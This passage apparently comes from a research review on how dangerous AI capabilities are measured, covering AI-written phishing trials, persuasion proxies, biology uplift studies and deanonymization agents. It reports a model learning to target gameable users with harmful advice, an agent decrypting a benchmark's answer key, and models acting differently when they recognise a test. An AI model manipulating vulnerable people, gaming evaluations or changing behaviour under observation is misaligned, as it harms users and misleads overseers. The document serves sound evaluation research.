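Other gains seem to depend on the issue and on how the researchers tailored the message. Argyle and colleagues describe a study by Tappin and colleagues that tested messages in advance and used machine learning to pick the most effective ones for each group. GPT-4 had no such test results and tailored its messages from a list of attributes. Velez and colleagues note that in the Tappin study, targeted and random messages both shifted opinion on universal basic income, but only the targeted ones clearly did so on an immigration policy.

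Few studies have tested personalised AI persuasion. The literature review in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

### Phishing emails sent to volunteers

Phishing emails try to get people to open a malicious link or hand over information, and spear phishing tailors them to the recipient. Researchers can send harmless versions to volunteers and record who clicks. Nobody can click a link they never received, so the click rate is already a treatment effect, which avoids one difficulty of persuasion research. But the click rate alone doesn't show how much of the effect comes from tailoring.

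Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, randomly divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups of about 25:

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to pass email filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts, the same for the whole group | 54% |
| Written by AI from a profile of each person | 54% |
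| Written by AI from a profile, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI emails, at 54%, did 42 points better than the spam, but that gap doesn't measure the value of tailoring alone because the emails also differed in quality. The experts' shared email did just as well as the individual AI ones, which is only weak evidence that tailoring to the individual added nothing. The writers were different, and with 25 people per group the trial could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 35 points or more. To isolate tailoring, the trial should have sent some volunteers an AI email made for another volunteer and others a generic AI email.

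The researchers also scored the profiles the AI had gathered from the web. They judged 88% to be accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described somebody else. The volunteers had stated their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find than strangers.

Errors in a profile matter because wrong details can reduce a message's effect by more than right ones increase it. In the political trials, true details added 0.43 points in 2025, while messages with false details did 3.1 points worse than a generic message in 2024. At those rates, tailoring would beat a generic message only if the details were right nearly nine times in ten. The figures come from different trials, so the calculation is only illustrative, and fraud may work differently.

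In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working Americans about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight simulated phishing emails for each, at four levels of detail. The lowest level mentioned only the workplace, and the highest added a colleague and a shared project. The odds that participants said they would open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Participants said that details that fitted their work helped, but wrong or vague ones raised suspicion.

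Participants were answering questions about hypothetical emails and knew that every message was simulated phishing. Seeing several levels of detail side by side may also have made the differences stand out. Francia and colleagues chose this design because a field trial would have meant sending deceptive messages about real colleagues to real workplaces. They contrast it with a field experiment by Czybik and colleagues, who sent AI-written emails based on web searches to about 7,700 people and counted clicks. A trial of that size, split evenly into two groups, could reliably detect a rise in the click rate from 10% to 12%.

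### Older volunteers and the effect of recruitment

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. The emails, recruits and instructions all differed from those behind the earlier 54%, so the lower rate does not show that older people are harder to fool. The trial also had no younger group or human-written emails for comparison.

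What volunteers learn when they sign up can change how suspicious they are. The older volunteers knew they had joined a behavioural study on emails, then received up to three unfamiliar emails within a few days. Heiding and Lermen think this may have made them more cautious than usual. The university volunteers expected targeted marketing emails, and the researchers didn't mention phishing or tracking until afterwards. People who expect an email from a study may be less wary of an unfamiliar sender, which would raise the click rate.

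Some volunteers may never have seen the emails. In the 2024 study, only 60 of the 101 were active, meaning they claimed their reward within a week or clicked. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the true click rates could be higher for this reason. But dividing the roughly 45 clicks by the 60 active people would give a misleading 75%, because the active group includes everyone who clicked but leaves out anyone who read the email, ignored it and forgot the reward.

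### From a click to a loss

The 12 people Heiding and Lermen describe as "compromised" had clicked links that led to a page explaining the study. In a real fraud, they would still have had to enter a password or send money. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

The expected loss per email depends on more than the click rate:

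expected loss = share who click × share of those who then pay × average payment

An email with a higher click rate can take less money. Suppose 54% of people click on a polished email and 2% of those who click pay, while 12% click on a crude one and 20% of those pay. If the payments are equal, the crude email takes more than twice as much money (2.4% of recipients pay, against 1.1%). This could happen if a crude email puts off everyone except the most trusting people. A click is good evidence that an email got past someone's first suspicions, but we can't use click rates to rank two systems by the money they would steal.

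Counting clicks also misses harm to other people. Among Francia and colleagues' participants who said they wouldn't click, more detailed messages led to fewer reports and more deletions. An employee who deletes a phishing email without reporting it is safe, but the security team doesn't learn about it and a colleague may later get the same email.

### Choosing whom to approach

None of the trials above tested selection, because the researchers decided who received a message. To test it, an evaluator could have a system rank people by how susceptible it expects them to be, then randomly decide who gets the message at every rank. If the message has a larger effect on highly ranked people than on everyone else, the system can identify susceptible people.

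*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) proposes testing whether a model can predict if a person with certain demographic characteristics would find an argument convincing, which avoids running a new human trial for every model. But a model that can predict who will agree with an argument may not be able to predict whose mind it will change. Someone who has always wanted stricter gun laws will probably find an argument for them convincing, but a persuader gains nothing by approaching that person.

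Records of real fraud don't provide natural labels for the choice of victim, because they don't measure how susceptible each group is. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported nearly $4.9 billion in online fraud losses in 2024, from over 147,000 victims, or about $33,000 each. The figures leave out people who never reported a loss, and they don't show how many people ignored a scam attempt.

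A victim may be chosen for several reasons at once. According to *Bridging the Protection Gap* (2024), older adults are more vulnerable because impairments are more common among them, and more desirable as targets because they have more savings and are often ashamed to report fraud. A system that picked the richest people would bring in more money without finding anyone easier to deceive. The most profitable victim isn't always the one who suffers most, since a $5,000 loss that annoys one person may cause another to lose their home. Before labelling anybody, an evaluator has to decide whether a good choice of victim means the person who is easiest to deceive, the most profitable or the most harmed.

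### Simulated users whose vulnerability is in the profile

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated vulnerable users instead of finding real ones. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from simulated users who talked to it about problems such as gambling or drinking. Some users were "gameable", meaning that the model could get good ratings from them by behaving harmfully. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating nearly everyone else properly.

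The labels are perfect because the researchers wrote them. They had another model write the users' profiles and told it to imply that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. One profile described a woman as "extremely trusting of the chatbot therapist's advice". The researchers also decided how each type of user would rate harmful advice. The profiles therefore gave the trained model a clear written sign of vulnerability that was always right.

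In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, the researchers replaced the description of each type with an arbitrary one, so that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it behave more cautiously at first. So the model doesn't need a concept of vulnerability to target users. It learned which users rewarded harmful advice, and would presumably have used any reliable sign that identified them.

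Another variant comes closer to testing whether a model can recognise a vulnerable person, because both types of user had identical profiles and the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. If each harmful conversation counts as a decision to target someone, its precision was 75 / (75 + 20), or 79%, with equal numbers of each type. If only 2% of users were gameable and the rates stayed the same, precision would be about 7%, or 13 users wrongly targeted for every gameable one. The rates would probably change, as Williams and colleagues point out, because harmful advice brings less reward when few users reward it. Still, the striking result with 2% gameable users comes from a variant in which profiles revealed who was gameable.

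The profile also influenced the scoring. A second AI model judged whether each response was harmful, and for milder problems such as overeating, it didn't count encouragement as harmful unless it had information showing that the user was gullible. Williams and colleagues estimate that without this information the harm score could reach at most about 85%. The 75% is therefore close to that estimated maximum.

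Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, because of the cost and the ethical problems, and they don't claim to know how common such behaviour would be. Their experiment does show that a model can learn to select victims through feedback alone, without instructions to look for them. Average scores can easily miss this behaviour, since the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two gameable users on average, and about one sample in eight would include none.

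## Proxy tasks and what they stand for

Williams and colleagues simulated vulnerable users because testing a manipulative model on real ones would have been unethical. Their experiment is a proxy task, a checkable stand-in for the harmful act. A proxy is useful only if its results apply to the real harm. Medical researchers have the same problem with the substitutes they use in drug trials and have worked out what a good substitute must do.

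### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, something that appears early, instead of the outcome that matters to patients. In multiple sclerosis, for example, lasting disability develops slowly, so researchers may count relapses in the first year. According to *Informed decision‐making*, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a good surrogate must show clearly how treatments differ in their effect on the real outcome. If a trial finds that two treatments don't differ on the surrogate, they shouldn't differ on the outcome either.

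*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, lists the four conditions that researchers usually test:

1. The treatment improves the outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. Once researchers account for the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

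Correlation between a proxy and an outcome is not enough on its own. Suppose two AI models each write a message to 1,000 people. The proxy is whether readers call the message convincing, and the outcome is whether they change their minds. Assume that nobody would have changed their mind without a message.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the message convincing | 800 | 500 |
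| Of these, changed their minds | 120 (15%) | 150 (30%) |
| Readers who called it unconvincing | 200 | 500 |
| Of these, changed their minds | 10 (5%) | 50 (10%) |
| All readers who changed their minds | 130 (13%) | 200 (20%) |

With either model, readers who called the message convincing were three times as likely to change their minds as other readers, so the proxy predicts the outcome well. More readers called model A's messages convincing (80%, against 50% for model B), but fewer changed their minds (13% against 20%). The fourth condition fails because, among readers who called the message convincing, model B changed minds at twice the rate of model A. Perhaps people admire the elegance of model A's arguments without being persuaded by them.

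Few surrogates meet Prentice's standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard "probably unrealistic", and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* considers it sound but impractical for most trials. The standard still gives evaluators the right question to ask of a proxy, which is whether a model that outperforms another on it will also do more harm.

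### Games in which one model manipulates another

The *o1 system card* (2024) describes two games that OpenAI used to measure manipulation. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the mark, who has supposedly just received $100 and should use it rationally. Across 1,000 conversations, OpenAI counted how often the mark paid and how much of the $100,000 at stake the con artist obtained. In MakeMeSay, the tested model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without saying it first. The tested model wins if GPT-4o says the word and can't identify it as the codeword afterwards.

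Both games have clear winners, but how models rank at manipulation depends on the game and how it is scored. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model. Deep research, OpenAI's research agent, obtained the most money, 21% of the total, because GPT-4.5 often asked for only two or three dollars. In MakeMeSay, GPT-4.5 won 72% of games, while deep research won 24%, fewer than the older GPT-4o.

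OpenAI didn't compare either game with human players in these system cards, so we don't know which ranking would hold for people. A language model playing the mark also has nothing to lose. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4.5 card that it was reconsidering its approach because real persuasion also depends on how people personalise messages, distribute them and present them over time. The influence operations it had detected often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a short game has little room for.

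### Simulated listeners and average effects

A simulated listener takes the place of a participant in a persuasion trial. An evaluator usually gives a language model a person's profile and asks for its opinion before and after a message. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a more structured design that stores the listener's beliefs as probabilities. At each turn, the program splits the persuader's message into claims, updates the probabilities and then puts the listener's reply into words.

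Simulated listeners could reproduce the average change of opinion in a group of people, or they could predict which individuals change their minds. The average is enough to compare two persuaders, but an evaluator would need the individual predictions to test how well a persuader chooses its victims.

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, compared the average responses of real and simulated people to messages about climate change and plastic use. They recruited about 1,200 Americans, simulated a copy of each from self-reported traits, and added 1,200 invented people. All three groups answered the same questions and either read the same kinds of statements or talked to the same kinds of chatbots. After a chat that wasn't personalised, support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 among real people, 5.0 among their simulated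 copies and 10.1 among the invented people. The simulations clearly exaggerated the effect, though the ratios are rough because the before and after averages that the paper prints for real people imply a rise of 2.6 points.

Exaggeration would matter less if the simulations ranked the messages correctly. Doudkin and colleagues relied on such a ranking when they used 15,000 simulated conversations to narrow seven persuasion strategies to four. When they tried the four on people, none changed beliefs or policy support clearly more than letting the chatbot choose its own approach. For policy support after the intervention, the correlation between results from simulated and real participants across the strategies was −0.91. With only four strategies, a correlation that strong could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to trust the simulated ranking.

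A much larger comparison explains why a simulation can look realistic and still be wrong about effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 climate messages. They used three small, older models and compared them with two kinds of regression, which learn from real participants' answers. The errors are in percentage points:

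| Method | Average error on one person's answer | Average error on a message's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Language models, basic instructions | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Language models given answers from similar people | 22.8–25.0 | Larger than with basic instructions in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Language models told to reason from a psychological theory | No consistent change | 5.4–5.8 |

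The language models were almost as close as regression to people's answers, but their errors on the effects were about twice as large. Giving the models examples from similar people produced the most realistic answers but usually made their estimates of the effects less accurate. An evaluator without a human trial would have chosen that version, because they could judge only how realistic the answers looked. Across countries, the correlation between errors on the answers and errors on the effects was 0.10.

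Both kinds of error were largest for actions. GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants acted on their beliefs more than the real ones did. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.39 for the simulated participants and 0.11 for the real ones. This is a serious weakness for testing fraud, where the harm depends on what the victim does. In the petition trials, too, the methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got people to sign.

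### Which individuals change their minds

The errors of around 25 points on a person's answer already suggest that simulated listeners carry little information about individuals. But the average error can be small even when a simulation has no such information. If everybody's answer lies between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale, a simulated listener that always answers 50 is never more than ten points off. For this reason, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which matched simulated people with their real counterparts in 19 studies, reports the correlation between their answers as well as the average error.

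*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested the judgment directly, using old posts from r/ChangeMyView. The study paired each of 3,016 replies that had won a delta from the poster with another reply to the same post that had not. Eight models then played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. GPT-5.5 did best. Perfect agreement was never possible, since a poster may not have read every reply, but these results are very weak evidence that a model can stand in for a particular person.

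A persuader's measured success also depends heavily on which model plays the listener. Half of the replies had won a delta, but the error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about 33% of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%. The same persuader would therefore look more than twice as effective when tested on the Gemini model as on GLM. A panel of models wouldn't solve this, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. Posters tended to reward replies that brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post.

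### Ratings of persuasiveness

An evaluator can ask bystanders how persuasive a message is rather than simulate the listener. For its own test with r/ChangeMyView, OpenAI had models reply to existing posts and asked people to rate these replies and persuasive human ones from 1 to 5. It collected 3,000 ratings and calculated how often a randomly chosen AI reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one. For GPT-4o and o1, this was about 80% to 90% of the time, which OpenAI described as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. It set the threshold for clearly superhuman persuasion at the 95th percentile.

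The replies were meant to change the original posters' minds, but the ratings came from other people. The posters had awarded deltas to human replies that changed their views, but they never saw the AI replies, so OpenAI could not check the ratings of those replies against the posters' judgments.

Studies that compare AI and human persuaders more directly find a much smaller gap. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* puts the average difference at 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.09. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random person who heard from an AI ends up more persuaded than a random person who heard from a human about 51% of the time. The models and tasks differ from OpenAI's, but the unit also explains much of the contrast. People's attitudes vary for many reasons unrelated to the message, which keeps this percentage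 near 50% even when one persuader is clearly better. AI's 4.6-point lead over champion debaters would be only 55% on this measure, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. The same advantage therefore sounds far more alarming as a percentile based on ratings of messages than when measured by its effect on attitudes.

Ratings and games can also rank models differently. OpenAI asked people to choose the more persuasive of two short political messages, and o1 without its safety measures won 47.1% of the time against GPT-4o. But in the game MakeMeSay, the o1 models did about 20% better than GPT-4o.

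Some evaluators have a model do the rating, which is cheaper but works only for coarse distinctions. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to write messages at different levels of persuasive intensity and had an evaluator model guess the level. With GPT-4o as the writer, the evaluator was right 86% of the time with two levels but only 2% of the time with 100, where random guessing would be right 1% of the time. It gave certain numbers, such as 85, far too often. Some of the errors may come from the writer model, which probably can't produce 100 distinct intensities.

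### Willingness to try

Because of this result, Kowal and colleagues score only whether a model tries to persuade. In their Attempt to Persuade Eval, they tell a model to argue for a statement, while GPT-4o plays a person who rejects it. Another model labels each of the persuader's messages as an attempt or not, and a separate check identifies refusals. The 600 topics range from harmless opinions to terrorist recruitment and mass murder.

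To check the labels, three researchers read a sample of the messages, excluding obvious refusals. The evaluator model agreed with their majority judgment 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. On the most harmful topics, agreement was 77% and kappa 0.55. These results are far better than those for the simulated posters, mainly because it is easier to identify an attempt, which is visible in the text, than a change in someone else's mind.

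The choice of models for the other roles still affects the score. When GPT-4o was both persuader and listener, its attempt rate as persuader on the most harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65% across five evaluators. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the listener, the range was 57% to 74%, and GPT-4o refused 19% of the time instead of 28%. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the listener matters, since Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than in real ones.

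The attempt rate directly measures whether a model's safeguards stop it from complying. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the harmful acts, yet it tried to talk the simulated person into them in 59 cases. Kowal and colleagues argue that an attempt is worrying even if it fails, since the same message might work on someone more vulnerable. Testing such messages on real people would be indefensible, so for these topics the attempt rate may be the best available measure.

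The attempt rate is a poor proxy for persuasive ability. It gives zero to a skilled persuader that always refuses and 100% to an inept one that always complies. In the DeepMind trials, trying harder didn't reliably bring success either. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction, while attacks on other groups were associated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used fear and guilt when participants were already resisting.

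Willingness can also change quickly between versions and settings. In a later round, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found attempt rates near zero on the most harmful topics for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% when it reasoned briefly and 25% when it reasoned at length. Its ability to persuade presumably changed much less than that.

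### Guessing facts about a person instead of the name

Tests of deanonymization often use a proxy task in which the system guesses a writer's age, occupation or town but doesn't have to identify the writer. The evaluator measures the share of correct guesses. SynthPAI, the set of invented Reddit users, uses this proxy. It ranked models in the same order as real Reddit comments did, which supports using it to test how well models guess attributes, but not how well they identify people.

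Averaging accuracy across attributes gives each one equal weight, although some narrow down who the writer is much more than others. Suppose one model always gets a writer's sex right but never the town, and another does the reverse. Both score 50%. Among 330 million Americans, knowing the writer's sex leaves about 165 million candidates, while knowing that the writer lives in a particular town of 10,000 people leaves 10,000.

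The proxy also leaves out the search, which was the hard part in the AgentDoxx experiments. A model could guess every attribute correctly and never find the page that names the person, while an agent might identify someone by one unusual project without knowing their age or sex.

Guessing attributes measures a different harm directly. An employer who wants to know whether a job applicant is ill or pregnant already has the applicant's name, so a correct guess is enough to harm the applicant.

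### Knowledge tests and laboratory work in biology

Evaluators worry that AI could help people without training do dangerous laboratory work. Good proxies for this are hard to find in biology because models do well on written tests, but the harm also requires a person to carry out the work. The most explicit proxy is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. In the GPT-4.5 system card, every model OpenAI lists scored between 83% and 90% on WMDP's 1,520 biology questions.

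The format of the questions makes a large difference. When OpenAI rewrote multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols as open-ended questions, GPT-4.5 scored 18% and the best model 28%, compared with 42% for the median expert. Models have improved since then and beat experts on several biology benchmarks, but no written test shows how much a model helps somebody else.

Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used a somewhat closer proxy by giving biology problems to novices, who worked on a computer for up to 13 hours. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

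*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in a real laboratory. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together represent a complex procedure with both peaceful and harmful uses. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

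AI may have helped people in the trial. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned for far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds for the core tasks.

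The benefit in the laboratory was probably much smaller than on the computer, though the studies used different tasks and measured success differently. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers.

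The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have either. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine, and Zhang found that models often did better alone, which supports this explanation. However, heavier AI users were not significantly more successful at the one task where the researchers could check.

How long the result will hold depends on which explanation is right. If the main obstacle is that novices ask poor questions, it could shrink as people gain experience and the models get better at guiding them, whereas manual skill may take longer to teach.

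Even this trial is partly a proxy. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

### What a low or high score can show

A low score on a proxy can rule out a danger only if the harm requires the ability that the proxy measures. If a model can't answer basic questions about a procedure, it can't guide a novice through it. But a fraudster doesn't need to make a victim say a codeword, so deep research's 24% score in MakeMeSay doesn't rule out that it could help with fraud. Low persuasiveness ratings don't rule out much either, because a message that puts off most readers may still work on the few people a fraudster is looking for.

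The evaluator must also have measured the model's best performance. OpenAI says its scores are probably lower bounds, since better tools or instructions could raise them. Refusals are especially easy to mistake for inability. GPT-4.5 scored 0% on OpenAI's long questions about biological threats with its safety measures on, because it declined to answer. Without them, it scored up to 59% on one group of questions.

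When a harm requires steps that the proxy leaves out, a high score is a reason for concern but doesn't show that the model can cause the harm. The level of concern should depend on how hard those steps are, which can be measured with a study like the laboratory trial.

A proxy saturates when nearly every model scores close to the maximum. WMDP's biology questions had saturated by the time of GPT-4.5. A saturated test can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in a model, and it can hardly show whether the next model is more dangerous. Evaluators then need a harder or more direct test, but saturation doesn't mean that the harm has become possible.

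Scores can also cluster near zero. If a model makes no attempt to persuade on 100 harmful topics, then by the rule of three its true rate on similar topics could still be as high as 3%, which could mean many attempts in a service with millions of users.

More direct tests are much slower. The Attempt to Persuade Eval takes about ten minutes to run on a commercial model, while the laboratory trial took eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released newer models.

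## What a score on constructed cases shows

A right answer on a constructed case is evidence that a system can identify people, but only if the system used clues that a real target would also leave. A wrong or missing answer is evidence of inability only if the system was trying to identify the person.

### Clues that the evaluator leaves behind

Redacted text can still contain information that a careful writer would never have given. For example, Lermen and colleagues replaced the names of founders' projects with general descriptions, but their agent could still infer from those descriptions that it should look for a founder.

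The model that wrote the AgentDoxx interviews had instructions to put a bracketed placeholder wherever a name or email address would have appeared. Published interviews often contain similar marks, so a real attacker could also use them as clues, but a pseudonymous forum post doesn't show where its author left something out.

Generated text can also repeat the wording of its source. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the interviews using the subjects' own web pages. If a page mentions "seagrass restoration in shallow estuaries" and the interview uses nearly the same words, a search engine can match the two without any clever inference by the agent. Real people probably don't follow the wording of their websites as closely when they talk.

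One of Wen and Li's experiments fits this suspicion. On a sample of 143 transcripts, masking named entities lowered average accuracy from 75.1% to 62.0%, and paraphrasing the masked text lowered it further, to 45.9%. The paraphrase may also have blurred some details, so borrowed wording may explain only part of the 16-point drop. But masking and paraphrasing together changed only 1.5% of the characters, and a fuller rewording might have lowered the agents' accuracy more.

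An attacking model from the same developer as GPT-5.4-mini might also pick up its hints more easily. Any such advantage can't have been large, because the five best configurations used models from four developers and scored within 1.3 points of one another.

Sometimes an agent finds the answer key. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a benchmark of hard-to-find web facts and decrypted its answers. An agent can also come across answers to such benchmarks by accident in academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. Correct answers obtained in either way aren't evidence that the agent can find obscure facts.

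### Names remembered and names found

No model can have read the AgentDoxx interviews during training, but their subjects are real people with public pages. To test how often models could identify these people using what they had learned in training, Wen and Li turned off web search for four models. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, whose weights are public, still named the right person in 15% to 28% of transcripts. GPT-4.1 Mini did so in 2.8%.

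In the runs with search, they looked at when the name first appeared. If a model searched for the right name before any search result could have supplied it, the name must have come from memory or a guess. If it searched for the name only after a result had contained it, the model had probably found it there. They then reran both groups of transcripts without search:

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
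|---|---|---|
| Searched for the name before seeing it (share of all transcripts) | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Of these, still correct without search | 81% | 80% |
| Searched for the name only after seeing it (share of all transcripts) | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| Of these, still correct without search | 25% | 18% |

The timing is therefore a good but imperfect guide to where a name came from. About half of these two models' successes depended on recalling people from training. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and two Gemini models found three to five times as many names as they recalled. All five configurations had nearly the same accuracy, but the scores of Terra and the Gemini models are better evidence of how a model would perform on a private individual who is absent from its training data.

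Lermen and colleagues didn't run a test without search. They suspect that most training data includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. Their main reply to the worry about memory is that longer reasoning improved performance, which they consider some evidence that memory alone can't explain the results. Longer reasoning raised recall at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5% in the film test, but in the LinkedIn test it helped only at 99% precision.

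This is weak evidence, because reasoning can also help a model use what it remembers. The three open-weight models that named people without search averaged 6,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per transcript. The design of the film test is more reassuring, because a model relying on memory would have to recall that two sets of film opinions had appeared under one username. That seems unlikely when the two sets had only one film in common.

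The agent is more likely to have relied on memory in the web search for 338 Hacker News users, because it had to return a name and some of the users had founded known projects. Repeating that test without search would settle much of the question and would be cheap, since the original runs cost only $1 to $4 per profile.

Lermen and colleagues add that memorisation wouldn't reduce the threat, because the training data covers many social media platforms. This is true for people in that data, who lose their anonymity whether a model has memorised their name or finds it. But a score that relies on memorisation overstates the risk to someone whose account is too new to be in the data.

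### Wrong and missing answers

A system can fail to name someone because it refused, because its settings were poor or because it couldn't work out the answer. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) reports that refusals depended on how a request was worded, so they are an unreliable sign of inability. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals and abstentions together when they tried to identify the scientists Anthropic interviewed. Their agent may therefore have been able to identify some of the 22 people it didn't name.

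Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model is set to do. On AgentDoxx, GPT-5 Mini identified 24.8% of subjects with minimal reasoning and 38.7% with high reasoning. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 38.9% to 48.1%. An evaluator who had tested only the lower settings would have underestimated both models, GPT-5 Mini by more than a third.

To see what happens when a model is supposed to hold back, Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify anyone or help others do so. They used the 143 transcripts mentioned above, all of which at least one configuration had solved before, so the starting accuracies are higher than on the full set. Average accuracy over 12 configurations fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. The search records show how much that fall conceals:

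| Configuration | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the instruction | Transcripts where it named anyone | Transcripts where its search results contained the subject's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0% | 4 of 143 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 95.1% | 0% | 0 of 143 | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 86.0% | 13.3% | 19 of 143 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 72 of 143 | 67% |
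| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 139 of 143 | 57% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra with the highest reasoning both scored zero, but Gemini usually kept searching until the subject's name appeared. In 99% of the cases where it named nobody, it still described the person's identifying details. Anyone who could read its search results or its explanation might have identified the person. Terra mostly returned an empty answer, and its searches turned up the name far less often.

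The 62% is a far better guide to Gemini's ability than the zero, because without the instruction, models nearly always identified the person once the name had appeared in the search results. Still, the name's appearance doesn't prove that Gemini had recognised the subject. An evaluator who wants to measure ability should record what an agent retrieves as well as what it answers. Even then, an agent that gives up early, as Terra may have done, will look less capable than it is.

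### Models that recognise a test

A model may also change its behaviour because it suspects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open-weight models judge whether conversations came from evaluations, and 24 did better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819.

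Much of this came from models recognizing benchmark-style formatting. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which that formatting was no longer correlated with being an evaluation, the best score fell to 0.622 and some of the stronger models dropped to about chance.

In one experiment, 35 models received harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Reminding models of consequences therefore seems to make them more cautious, whether the consequence is a grade or actual harm. Calling the situation hypothetical made some models more compliant, one of them by 30 points.

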